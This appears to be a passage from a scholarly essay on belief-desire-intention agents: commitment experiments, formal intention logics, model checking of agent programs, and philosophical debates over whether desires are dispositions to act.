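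More committed agents tended to score higher. As the world changed faster, the most committed agent's advantage over the least committed grew, peaked and then shrank, though it never became negative. According to Pollack, few new options come up in a slow world, and there is plenty of time to think about them. As the pace increases, the time saved by ignoring new options becomes more valuable. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more.

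The difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. The t statistic, which compares the size of a difference with the scatter in the scores, was 1.1 at the slowest rate, rose to 7.0 at an intermediate one, and was 0.7 at the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly every task.

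Pollack's most committed agent never did worse on average than her least committed one, whereas Georgeff's robot that never replanned did badly when its world changed quickly. This is probably because Pollack's agent could still reconsider when an option triggered its override. Tileworld is deliberately artificial, and Pollack concludes only that filtering is worth trying in more complex systems. Still, the results support Bratman's argument that plans are useful because thinking takes time. They don't bear on his later argument about self-governance.

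### Landing aircraft at Sydney

In 1995 a BDI system called OASIS was being tested on live radar data at Sydney airport. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several others that modelled the wind, checked trajectories and worked out the landing order. As many as 70 or 80 agents could run at once. According to Rao and Georgeff, the agent responsible for the landing order kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. On the classical decision-theoretic view, it should have recalculated the whole sequence when the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still meet its assigned time.

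Engineers also used PRS and dMARS to diagnose faults on the space shuttle, manage telecommunications networks and business processes, and model air combat. In the air combat simulation, plans replaced FORTRAN rules that represented how pilots reason, and the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. Rao and Georgeff were describing their own group's work and comparing it with older code, but their explanation is plausible. Each plan includes the conditions under which it applies, so a user can add one for a new situation without rewriting the others. An engineer could get this benefit by writing programs as collections of plans, without accepting Bratman's Claim.

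### Where desire went

Rao and Georgeff start from a fairly ordinary notion of desire, on which an agent can have many desires at once and these can conflict. These two features are how they distinguish desires from goals as other AI researchers define them. For example, an air traffic system may have to land two aircraft at particular times and also maximize runway use, when it cannot do all of this. But they add that a system might work out its objectives each time it needs them, in which case it would have no stored desires.

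The programming languages represent much less of desire. AgentSpeak has achievement goals, such as `!at(lab)`, and test goals, which look something up in the agent's beliefs. Jason has a test called `.desire`, but according to the manual it checks for a goal that the agent currently has. In the basic language, an achievement goal is mostly an instruction to find a plan and run it. Sardina and Padgham call this a procedural view of goals and contrast it with a declarative view, on which a goal is a state of affairs to reach. A robot with a purely procedural goal of getting to the lab has finished when its plan has finished, wherever it is. With a declarative goal, the robot can stop early if someone carries it to the lab, and try again if its plan ends somewhere else.

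Georgeff says in his contribution to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* that a goal may simply be the value of a variable, but it must represent a desired end state so that the system has a record of what its actions are for. An ordinary subroutine has no such record, so it can't recover from a failure unless the programmer foresaw it.

This is an advantage, but the robot still has much less than Nora has when she wants tea. A variable set to "lab" doesn't make the robot enjoy the thought of the lab or pay attention to news about it. The variable also does nothing by itself. The robot is disposed to go to the lab only because the interpreter searches for plans that match the robot's goals, so anyone who identifies desires with dispositions to act should look for the robot's desire in the whole program, not just the variable.

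Some of what the designers want never becomes a goal in the program. An OASIS aircraft agent could have met its arrival time in many ways, but its plans included only the trajectories that used the least fuel. Its goals included the arrival time but no preference for saving fuel, although the agent consistently acted as if it had one. The designers had weighed the options themselves and put the result into the plan library. In general, the goals in such a program have already been chosen and made consistent, so the program has little need to represent competing desires.

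CANPLAN2 restores a little of what is missing with a "motivation library" of rules that give the agent new goals when it acquires certain beliefs. For instance, a cleaning robot that isn't busy and believes the room is dirty may adopt the goal of a clean room, and drop it if other work comes in. Sardina and Padgham note that other researchers call such rules desires. The rules resemble standing desires because they stay inactive until a belief triggers them, but the programmer still has to write them.

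### Which parts are learned

Researchers have since replaced some of these handwritten parts with machine learning. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers, 50 of which use large language models. The survey includes agents whose designers never mention BDI, if their parts correspond at least roughly to those of a BDI agent. For example, if an agent stores what it knows about the world as text and consults the text before acting, the survey counts the text as the agent's beliefs.

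Most of the learning concerns beliefs and planning, with 81 of the papers covering planning, the representation of beliefs, or both. In one system from 2021, a decision tree suggests an action to a Jason agent by adding a belief, and the agent decides whether to follow the suggestion or rely on what experts wrote into it. A vision network could similarly give the delivery robot the belief that the corridor is blocked. But a network's output is usually a matter of degree, while the robot either has the belief `blocked(corridor)` or lacks it, so someone has to decide how confident the network must be before the robot changes its route. Networks are also often overconfident.

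Desire has received much less attention. In their text, Agiollo and Omicini mention six papers on representing desires, although their table lists fifteen. Several use neural networks to infer what *other* agents believe and want, rather than to give an agent desires of its own. Two systems from 2025 use a language model to turn a person's request into a goal and to explain the agent's actions in conversation, while a conventional symbolic program selects the plans. None of the 98 papers uses machine learning for option generation, the first step in Rao and Georgeff's loop. Agiollo and Omicini suggest this is because the step has to be reliable and a language model might make the agent consider irrelevant intentions.

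They recorded what kind of model each system used, how it represented beliefs or desires, whether it kept learning while the agent ran, and whether the code was public, as it was for 38 of the papers. They did not compare the systems' performance. They worry that people who build agents from language models increasingly treat beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary, and think this weakens the engineering of such systems. They may be right, but a survey of designs can't establish it. Testing the claim would take something like Pollack's experiment, in which the same language model is run with and without an explicit store of intentions.

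## What can be proved about a BDI agent?

An engineer who builds a BDI agent usually wants to know what it will do in situations nobody has tried. One way to find out is to define belief, desire and intention in a formal logic and derive what any agent that fits the definitions must do. Logicians began this work in the late 1980s, and their proofs are about an ideal agent. Another way is to have a computer check everything a finished program could do, which produces proofs about that particular program.

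### Possible worlds

The logics use possible-worlds semantics. A world is a complete way things might be, and they assign each agent a set of worlds that she considers possible. She believes whatever is true in all of them. If Nora hasn't looked in her fridge, there is milk in some of her worlds and none in others, so she has no belief either way. Goals and intentions have their own sets of worlds and follow the same rule, so an agent intends whatever is true in all her intention worlds.

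Logicians usually add conditions that make an agent's beliefs consistent and give her correct beliefs about what she does and doesn't believe. The semantics also makes her believe every logical truth and every consequence of her beliefs. This problem is known as logical omniscience, and most BDI logics accept it.

### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), tried to capture Bratman's ideas by stating exactly when an agent can drop a goal. They took belief and preference as basic. Each of their worlds is a single line of events, and the agent's preferred worlds are a selection from the worlds she believes possible. Meyer and colleagues give simplified versions of their definitions, which come to this:

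```
achievement goal:  AGOAL(p)  = PREFER(eventually p) and BEL(not p)
persistent goal:   PGOAL(p)  = AGOAL(p), and AGOAL(p) continues
                               until BEL(p) or BEL(never p)
intention:         INTEND(p) = PGOAL(p) and BEL(eventually, some
                               action of mine is followed by p)
```

Nora has the achievement goal of being in Paris if she is there at some point in all her preferred worlds and believes she isn't there yet. The goal is persistent if she keeps it until she believes she has arrived or never will. It is an intention if she also believes that something she does will get her there.

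Bratman argued that intention can't be defined in terms of other attitudes, so it is odd that a formal version of his theory defines it that way. The definition also requires an agent to believe he will do what he intends. This excludes Bratman's own example of the absent-minded cyclist, who intends to stop at the bookstore but has no belief that he will.

In the original version, an agent can also drop a persistent goal if some further condition comes true. For example, a student who has forgotten his key plans to climb the dormitory wall, but gives up the plan when someone else opens the door. Because the further condition can be anything, it is hard to prove much about agents in general.

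Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the original definitions of intention, which are more demanding than the simplified one. To intend an action, an agent must be committed to doing it immediately after believing that she is about to do it, so doing it by accident doesn't count. Cohen and Levesque wanted to deal with cases like Davidson's climber. They discuss Roderick Chisholm's example of a man who means to kill his uncle and becomes so agitated that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew didn't think this drive would kill his uncle, so he has not carried out his intention.

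Later writers adjusted the definitions, sometimes with strange results. In one variant, an agent who intends something must be willing to use any means she believes would work. If a rail strike leaves Nora no way to reach Paris except in a stolen car, she is committed to stealing one. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin were concerned about a general who wants another general to receive his message but is sure he will never find out whether it arrived. He could never drop this goal on the grounds that he had achieved it. They therefore redefined an achievement goal so that the agent aims to *believe* that the thing has happened. This is sensible for a program, which needs some signal to stop, but people can want things they will never know about, such as happy lives for their grandchildren after their own deaths.

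### Worlds that branch

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treated belief, goal and intention as three separate attitudes. In their model, each possible world is a tree with one past and many possible futures. The branches are the options open to the agent. An agent who is unsure of the facts considers several worlds possible.

For example, an aircraft agent in the OASIS system may not know the wind speed at some point on its route. In Rao and Georgeff's later description, there is one belief world for each possible wind speed, and its branches are the trajectories the aircraft could fly. Removing the branches on which the aircraft arrives at the wrong time gives the desire worlds, which the 1991 paper calls goal worlds. Keeping only the best remaining branches, judged by criteria such as fuel consumption, gives the intention worlds.

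Something is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them. Every belief world must contain a goal world as a smaller tree, and every goal world must contain an intention world. An agent therefore believes that what she intends is optional. She needn't believe that she will do it, so the cyclist can intend to stop at the bookstore after all.

### Three commitment strategies

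Rao and Georgeff then describe three rules for keeping or dropping an intention. Below, ◇p means that p eventually happens, and INT is short for INTEND(inevitable ◇p), the intention that p happen whatever else does:

```
blind:          INT → inevitable( INT until BEL(p) )

single-minded:  INT → inevitable( INT until
                      (BEL(p) or not BEL(optional ◇p)) )

open-minded:    INT → inevitable( INT until
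                      (BEL(p) or not GOAL(optional ◇p)) )
```

A blindly committed Nora keeps her intention to go to Paris until she believes that she has been there, even if every train and flight is cancelled. A single-minded Nora also drops the intention once she no longer believes that she can get there. An open-minded Nora drops it when going to Paris is no longer one of her goals, so she is the only one of the three who can cancel the trip because of an invitation to speak at a conference. Rao and Georgeff suggest that an agent might be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means.

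An agent programming language doesn't enforce any of these strategies by itself. The delivery robot is close to blindly committed only because its programmer gave it the fourth plan.

### Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has done what it intended. By definition, such an agent gives up an intention only once it believes that it has carried it out. A separate axiom, meant to rule out endless procrastination, requires agents to give up every intention eventually, so the agent must come to believe that it has succeeded. If its beliefs are always true, it will have succeeded.

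Cohen and Levesque had proved a similar theorem about persistent goals, and Munindar Singh produced a counterexample, which Creel quotes. Suppose Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe it will never happen, and he is never wrong about whether Kohl is there. According to the theorem, Kohl will get to the top. Neither man has to try, and Kohl doesn't have to know about the goal.

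The proof is valid, so the problem must lie in the assumptions. Cohen and Levesque also assume that agents eventually drop all their goals, and an agent can drop a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. Singh never believes that Kohl's ascent is impossible, so he must come to believe that it has happened, whereas in real life he could just go on hoping. He is never wrong about whether it has happened, so an assumption meant to constrain his attitudes ends up guaranteeing that Kohl makes the ascent.

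Rao and Georgeff's theorem has much the same weakness, and they admit that it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They therefore prove another theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs about where its actions lead. Such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will succeed. This theorem is more useful because the agent's own actions matter, but the agent can't guarantee that the conditions will hold. Something may force it to act unintentionally, or it may learn that its plan won't work.

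Singh also found that Cohen and Levesque's agents can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row. An agent that has just swung an axe at a tree believes it has just done so, but to intend another swing it would have to believe it hasn't just done so. Creel proposes that agents should intend actions for the sake of particular results, since the second swing makes a deeper cut than the first.

### The dentist

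A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. She doesn't intend to be in pain, but a badly designed logic will imply that she does, which logicians call the side-effect problem. Suppose that all her intention worlds are also belief worlds. She has the filling in every intention world, and the filling hurts in every belief world, so she is in pain in every intention world. Since she intends whatever is true in all her intention worlds, she intends the pain.

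In Cohen and Levesque's logic, this argument works for preference, because preferred worlds are always belief worlds. It doesn't always work for persistent goals. If the patient hears that her dentist uses an anaesthetic, she will stop preferring worlds in which she is in pain, even though she doesn't believe that she has been in pain or that she never will be, so being in pain was not a persistent goal of hers.

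Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't help if the patient *always* believes that the filling will hurt. But Creel lists this as a case in which a persistent goal of having the filling does not entail a persistent goal of being in pain. The two claims are compatible. The entailment fails because, for example, the dentist might retire. The patient would then give up on the filling and stop expecting the pain, without believing that she will never be in pain. But if she is certain of the pain throughout and gets her filling as planned, she prefers worlds with pain until she believes she is in pain, as the definition of a persistent goal requires. She also believes that something she does will be followed by pain, so on the simplified definition she intends the pain. To avoid this result, the definition would have to depend not only on what she goes on to do, but also on what she would do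 if someone offered her a painless filling.

Rao and Georgeff block the argument at an earlier step. In their logic, every belief world must contain a goal world, but there can also be goal worlds that don't correspond to any belief world. In one of these extra worlds, the patient has her filling and feels nothing. A goal has to hold in all the goal worlds, so this one world is enough to prevent pain from being a goal, however certain she is that the filling will hurt. Intentions work the same way. She still believes she will be in pain, so she can plan for it by bringing a strong painkiller.

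This solves the formal problem, but the logic has no rule for when to add an extra world. Someone describing Bratman's Terror Bomber could add a world in which the bombs fall on the school and nobody dies, and the bomber would then not intend the deaths either. Bratman distinguished the two bombers by how the deaths figured in their planning, which the sets of worlds don't represent.

### Desires that have to agree

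In the 1991 logic, goals are mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff replaced goals with desires, which they said could conflict, but that paper's logic still requires desires to be consistent.

If an agent wanted both p and not-p, both would have to be true in all her desire worlds, which is possible only if she has no desire worlds. In that case every proposition is trivially true in all of them, so she wants everything. A logician who wants to allow conflicting desires therefore has to do more than delete the axiom that forbids them.

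Milder conflicts, such as Bratman's between playing basketball and finishing his paper, are also a problem for the 1991 logic. If an agent has the goal that he inevitably plays basketball and the goal that he inevitably finishes the paper, he also has the goal that he inevitably does both, and so must believe that doing both is possible. The logic therefore describes what Bratman wants only after he has decided between the two. This is acceptable for specifying a program whose designers have already settled such conflicts, but it leaves out most of what people ordinarily call desire.

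### Checking a program

Rao and Georgeff suggest using the logic to verify an agent's behaviour before it runs, since an agent that stopped to prove theorems might never act. One method is model checking, in which a computer goes through all the states that a system can reach and tests whether a given property holds in every possible run.

Dennis, Fisher, Webster and colleagues (2012) describe a tool for doing this in *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*. The tool, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), extends a NASA program that checks Java software. Wherever more than one thing could happen next, AJPF follows one possibility, then backs up and tries the others. It skips any state it has already explored. It either establishes that the property always holds or produces a run in which the property fails.

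Suppose we checked whether the delivery robot, once it has the goal of being at the lab, always gets there eventually. The checker would find the runs in which a locked courtyard or undetected boxes keep the robot trying forever, provided that each failed attempt returns the robot to the same state. If every attempt added something to the robot's memory, no state would ever repeat, and the search might not finish.

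A property that looks obvious can fail too. The robot chooses the courtyard plan only when it believes that the corridor is blocked, yet it can go through the courtyard while believing that the corridor is clear. This can happen when it is handling two requests. After choosing the courtyard plan, the interpreter may carry out a step of the other delivery. If someone removes the boxes during that step and the robot notices, it still goes through the courtyard. A programmer could easily miss this, but a model checker that allowed for people moving boxes would find it.

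Webster, Fisher, Cameron and colleagues tried the method on a more serious system in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). They wrote a controller for an unmanned aircraft in an agent language called Gwendolen and used AJPF to check it against a small selection of the UK's Rules of the Air. These rules require, for instance, that two aircraft approaching each other head-on both turn right. For an agent program, the requirement becomes that the agent turns right whenever it *believes* another aircraft is approaching head-on.

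### Trillions of runs

Testing is the usual alternative to model checking, but a tester can try only some of the possible runs. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) calculates the number of possible runs for agents that respond to a failed plan by trying another plan for the same goal, assuming that any action might fail.

The simplest case is a goal with two plans, each consisting of one action. If nothing fails, there are two possible runs. If actions can fail, there are four successful runs and two unsuccessful ones. The agent may succeed with the first plan it tries, which can happen in two ways, or fail with one plan and succeed with the other, which can also happen in two ways. It may also fail with both, in either order.

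Suppose a plan has two goals like this as subgoals, with one action before them, one between them and one after. The plan has 16 successful runs and 31 unsuccessful ones. A goal with two such plans has 1,024 successful runs and 1,922 unsuccessful ones. Adding one more level in the same way gives an agent whose program contains only 62 actions, of which it performs 13 if nothing goes wrong. This agent has 128 possible runs if actions never fail, but about 6.3 trillion successful runs and 18.2 trillion unsuccessful ones if they can. Testing them all at a thousand runs a second would take nearly 800 years.

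Much of the growth comes from the ability to recover from failure, which is one of the main reasons for writing a BDI program. Many of these runs could not occur, because some plans are unusable in some situations. A tester also doesn't need to try every run; using each plan at least once takes far fewer tests. Still, with so many possible runs, a few hundred successful tests can establish little about rare combinations of failures. A model checker copes better because many runs pass through the same states, but the number of states also grows quickly. Twenty independent beliefs that can each be present or absent already give over a million combinations.

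### Beliefs in name

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. A programmer who calls a procedure `UNDERSTAND` may fool many people, including himself. McDermott suggested calling it `G0034` instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

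We can apply the same test to a verified agent by replacing `blocked(corridor)` with `G0034` throughout the delivery robot's program and calling its store of beliefs "list 1". Any proof about the program will still hold, but it will prove something like "the robot chooses the courtyard only when `G0034` is in list 1". Whether `G0034` has anything to do with boxes depends on the sensors. If a faulty camera adds it at random, the robot will take the courtyard for no good reason, and the proof will still be correct.

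Dennis, Fisher, Lincoln and colleagues accept this limitation in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2016). They verify the choices an agent makes given any beliefs it might have, and leave the physical system to a separate analysis. This division is reasonable, since no proof about a program alone could show that a camera works. But an aircraft with a verified controller can still collide with another aircraft that the controller hasn't detected.

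A more basic problem with the logics is that nothing in a typical BDI program determines which worlds are its belief worlds. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, argues that we can't claim a theory of agency describes real systems unless we can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. The logic of knowledge used in distributed computing meets this requirement. In that logic, a process knows something if it is true in every state of the whole system that the process can't distinguish from the current one, and the program determines which states these are.

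There are several ways to close this gap. Rao and Georgeff say that the stack of plans in a PRS agent efficiently represents the branches of its intention worlds. In KARO, a logic that Meyer and colleagues describe, committing to an action means adding it to an agenda, and an agent can't remove an action while it still intends to do it. Meyer and colleagues consider this much more computable than defining commitment by what happens in a possibly infinite future. In *GROVE*, Leask uses plans and their executions, which a program actually has. Leask defines a BDI agent by constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of its plans, and proves that the agent revises its intentions in a weakly rational way.

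The most direct answer is AJPF's, that an agent believes something if the corresponding item is in its belief store. This satisfies Wooldridge and avoids logical omniscience, because the store contains only what has been added to it. But it makes McDermott's question more pressing, because believing something now amounts to no more than having an entry in a list.

John McCarthy probably gave the best defence of such labels. In a passage that Creel quotes, he argued that ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. The robot's belief about the corridor does fairly well by this standard. If the robot's sensors work, the item appears when there are boxes in the way, and it makes the robot go round them. That is a large part of what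 we would mean by saying that a person believed the corridor was blocked, and it remains true if we rename the item. The robot's goal of being at the lab does less well, because when we say that Nora wants tea, we usually mean more than that she will keep trying to get some.

The labels matter most when someone decides what to prove. Suppose an engineer verifies that the robot never intends to harm anyone, meaning no item called `harm` appears among its intentions. This is very easy to prove if the programmer never used the word. A robot that drives through a crowded corridor at full speed would pass, and so would one with a plan called `clear_path` that consists of ramming whoever is in the way. The side-effect problem does not arise, because a program has only the goals that are written into it, but the check also misses harm that the robot uses as a means. To rule out the ramming, the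 engineer has to check for the action itself, whatever its name in the program.

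## What does it mean to call a desire a disposition?

The delivery robot keeps trying to reach the lab, and on the dispositional account, wanting to be there can't be much more than that. Most philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have assumed something like this account. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call it the main dogma about desire because many debates rely on it but few people defend it in detail. The details matter because the simplest versions are plainly false.

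### Janet's mango

A person can want something without trying to get it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango, but she has run out of them and isn't willing to go shopping. Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get" would therefore be too narrow as a definition of wanting.

We might say instead that she is *disposed* to get one, since she would do so if it were less trouble. To desire something would then be to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. That definition covers Janet, but it also covers a woman who stutters, who is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering but doesn't necessarily want to stutter. The definition also fails when people have false beliefs. If Nora wants tea and thinks it is in the left-hand cupboard when it is in the right-hand one, she is disposed to open the left-hand cupboard,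 which won't get her any tea.

Both problems arise because the definition leaves out belief. On a better version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Nora opens the left-hand cupboard because she believes the tea is there. The woman who stutters isn't disposed to do what she believes is likely to make her stutter. If she learned that coffee made her stutter worse, she wouldn't drink more of it for that reason.

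Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984) defines desire and belief in terms of each other. Someone desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P, supposing that her beliefs, "whatever they are", were all true. She believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires, whatever those are, supposing that P and her other beliefs were true. On this definition, Nora can want tea without having thought about cupboards as a means to it, as long as she is disposed to do what would tend to get her tea if all her beliefs were true.

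Read strictly, Stalnaker's definition still counts the woman as wanting to stutter, because her way of speaking would produce the stutter even in a world where all her beliefs were true. The same problem arises with the patient who expects her filling to hurt. She is disposed to go to the dentist, and if her beliefs are true, going there will cause her pain, so by this definition she seems to want the pain. We can solve this by taking the words "whatever they are" to mean that the disposition must adapt as the agent's beliefs change. The patient then doesn't count as wanting the pain, because she would still go to the dentist if she came to believe that an anaesthetic would prevent it, and she wouldn't slam a door on her hand if she came to believe that doing so would cause the same pain.

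Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, makes two further changes. First, he replaces beliefs with "doxastic states", which include perceptions and memories, because Nora may just see the tea and reach for it. This also leaves open the possibility that dogs have desires even if they don't have beliefs. Second, he requires only the *relevant* states to be accurate, meaning those about where to find the desired thing or how to get it, so Nora can be wrong about what day it is and still get her tea.

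### The pull of a magnet

When Nora stays on the phone instead of making tea, the versions above imply that the call masks her disposition to make it. A desire might instead be a disposition to be *motivated* to act. Nora's disposition then shows itself during the call, because she is motivated to get up, though not strongly enough to do so. Since motivation comes in degrees, this version also makes natural sense of one desire being stronger than another. Even a person who can't move at all can be motivated on this account.

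Whether this is progress depends on what "being motivated" means. If it means wanting to act, the account explains desire in terms of desire. If it means feeling an urge, the account is no longer only about action. If it means being inclined to act, a desire is a disposition to acquire a disposition, and it is unclear why we shouldn't call the inclination itself the desire. Pineda-Oliva distinguishes desires from dispositions to form them, and he counts a love of chocolate as the latter. He says that someone who loves chocolate tends to form desires to eat some, and that each of these desires goes away once she has eaten, while her love of chocolate remains.

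A defender could compare motivation to a magnet's pull on a nail glued to a table, which is real although the nail doesn't move. But physicists can measure the magnet's pull without removing the glue, whereas we usually judge how motivated Nora was by asking what she would have done without the phone call. So it seems better to keep "disposed to act" and treat the call as interference.

### The newspaper stand

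The best-known argument for the account comes from Michael Smith (not the Smith who wrote about bootstrapping). In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) first argues against the idea that desires are feelings, which people know about simply by having them. Suppose John goes out of his way every morning to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter, though he could get the same paper on his usual route. He sincerely denies that he goes there to look at himself, yet he would stop going if the owner took the mirrors down. It seems that he wants to look at himself and doesn't know it. If this desire were a feeling, he could hardly fail to notice it.

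Feelings also have the wrong kind of object to be desires, or no object at all. Nora's desire is that she drink some tea, but a pang of hunger is not a pang *that* something be the case. Even if a feeling accompanied every desire, we would still have to explain what makes each desire a desire for one thing and not another.

Smith (2004), in *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, summarises the rest of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

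1. Anyone with a motivating reason to do something has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world is to fit.
3. To be in such a state is to be disposed to bring its object about.
4. Desires are states of this kind, and beliefs are not.
5. So every motivating reason includes a desire.

A motivating reason explains a person's action, whether or not it justifies that action. It consists of a desire for some goal and a belief that connects the action with that goal. When Nora fills the kettle, her reason consists of a desire to drink tea and a belief that she will drink some if she fills it. This is very close to Davidson's primary reason, though Davidson allowed any pro-attitude in place of the desire. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* argues that his more permissive view isn't really Humean.

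The third step depends on Smith's reading of direction of fit. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive and to dispose her to bring p about. So when Nora finds no milk in the fridge, she stops believing there is some but still wants some.

Many opponents reject the fourth step. Smith (1989) describes the view of Mark Platts and John McDowell that cognitive states alone can be motivating reasons. On this view, judging that racism is wrong might be enough to move someone to act against it. Smith objects that the judgment would need both directions of fit, and so would have to both disappear and persist in response to the same perception. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this objection treats two contents as one. The belief is that racism is wrong, and the desire that comes with it is that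 there be less racism. A single state could respond to evidence about whether racism is wrong and still move the person to reduce it. The notes conclude that Smith can then appeal only to simplicity, on the grounds that admitting such states would explain nothing more.

The conclusion may also be less substantial than it looks. Philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any state that motivates, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* observes. McDowell could accept that motivation requires a desire in this sense and still hold that some moral judgments are such desires. Philip Pettit objected almost immediately, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's arguments did not settle the central issue.

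### Puddles on a dry road

Sobel and Copp object to Smith's explanation of direction of fit. He defines a belief that p partly by its tendency to cease when the person has a "perception with the content that not p". If this perception were a belief, or implied one, he would be using belief to explain belief, so it has to be a mere appearance. But an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles ahead on a hot day has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Similarly, no appearance will shake Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

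Desires can fail the test too. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing, and then she switches to another team. While she supports them, she wants them to win, but this desire disappears just when Smith says it should survive.

Smith might say that the driver must *take* the appearance as evidence before it threatens her belief. Sobel and Copp reply that taking something as evidence is having a belief about it, so the account is still circular. Smith might also stress the word "tends" and say that the driver's knowledge of mirages masks a tendency that is still there. Sobel and Copp deny that the tendency is still there, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

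Sobel and Copp also consider Smith's suggestion that we can identify some desires by a person's willingness to buy lottery tickets. On this test, if Sue wants the 49ers to win, she should be prepared to pay for a chance of it. They object that she wants the team to win a real contest, which nobody can give her as a prize. Alex Gregory's *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) instead argues for returning to a normative reading, on which beliefs and desires differ in what ought to happen to each. Sobel and Copp had already objected to this strategy. They think beliefs and desires answer to different norms because the two states already differ in some other respect, just as murder is wrong because of non-moral facts about it.

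These objections weaken Smith's argument more than the dispositional account. Stalnaker doesn't mention direction of fit in his definitions, and Sobel and Copp allow that beliefs and desires may differ in a range of causal roles, provided nobody tries to reduce the difference to one simple test. But Smith needs a sharp contrast to show that no belief could play the role of a desire.

### The nervous server

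Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to the versions of the dispositional account that mention belief. A tennis player thinks that if he serves in a certain way, he will double-fault. The thought makes him so nervous that he becomes disposed to serve that way. He is therefore disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, but he doesn't want to double-fault.

We can reply that a desire to double-fault would dispose the server to use other means as well. Stepping on the baseline while serving is also a fault, so a player who wanted to double-fault could do that twice. The nervous server has no inclination to do so. This reply works as long as his nerves affect only one movement. If thinking of *any* way to fault made him do it, he would be disposed to use other means too, but he still wouldn't want to fault.

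The server's case resembles that of Davidson's climber, whose hold loosens because the thought of letting go unnerves him. In both cases, a belief leads to a movement in the wrong way. John Hyman notes in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) that some philosophers regard wayward causation by desires as a special case of something that happens with dispositions generally. The server's nerves may only mimic a desire to double-fault, as the foam dish mimics fragility. That is plausible, but we still need to say which ways are the right ones.

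Ruth Millikan and David Papineau offer a way to do this by appealing to biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if disease has left it unable to. On their variant of the account, a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it. The server's belief may cause a double fault, but that isn't its function. A desire may also fail to dispose anyone to act, just as a heart may fail to pump.

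Natural selection can't have favoured wanting to visit Paris in particular, so the function has to belong to the general machinery that produces actions, which fulfils it by satisfying whatever desires a person has. More awkwardly, functions of this kind depend on history. If an exact duplicate of Nora came into existence by chance, it would walk into the kitchen and fill the kettle, but would have no biological functions and therefore no desire for tea. And the variant doesn't by itself distinguish desires from beliefs about what is good, which might also have the function of moving people to act.

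### Who killed the victim?

Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief and belief in terms of desire, so someone who understood neither would apparently learn nothing from his definitions. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, explains why defining only one of them doesn't work either. Suppose we say that a person believes something if she is disposed to assert it when asked. She may believe it but not want to say so. Schlosser thinks that treating this as merely a mask overlooks the nature of belief, which is partly to lead to different behaviour when combined with different desires.

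Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, usually solve this problem by defining all the states at once, a method David Lewis worked out in 1972. Lewis compared it to a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and explains that X, Y and Z plotted the murder, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X gave Z a lead pipe. The detective names nobody and describes each plotter partly by what he did with the others. But if only one trio fits the story, that is enough to identify each of them.

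A very small version for Nora might look like this:

There are inner states x and y such that going without tea tends to cause x, seeing tea in the cupboard tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause opening the cupboard.

Nora wants tea if and only if
   there are such states and she is in x.

Nora believes there is tea in the cupboard if and only if
   there are such states and she is in y.
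```

Neither definition uses "wants" or "believes" to say what the states are. Philosophers call a sentence that replaces a theory's terms with variables in this way a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. A serious version would need many more states and connections, since many things besides desire and belief could fit the three lines. Defining belief and desire together would also help Smith with one half of Sobel and Copp's dilemma, because the state that drives out a belief could then itself be a belief.

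Schlosser argues that even a behaviourist, who wants to define mental states by dispositions to behave, can use this solution by letting x and y stand for the causal bases of those dispositions, as a certain molecular structure is the causal basis of a glass's fragility. But this changes the account, because Nora's desire is then something inside her that helps cause her trip to the kitchen, and no longer just her tendency to go there.

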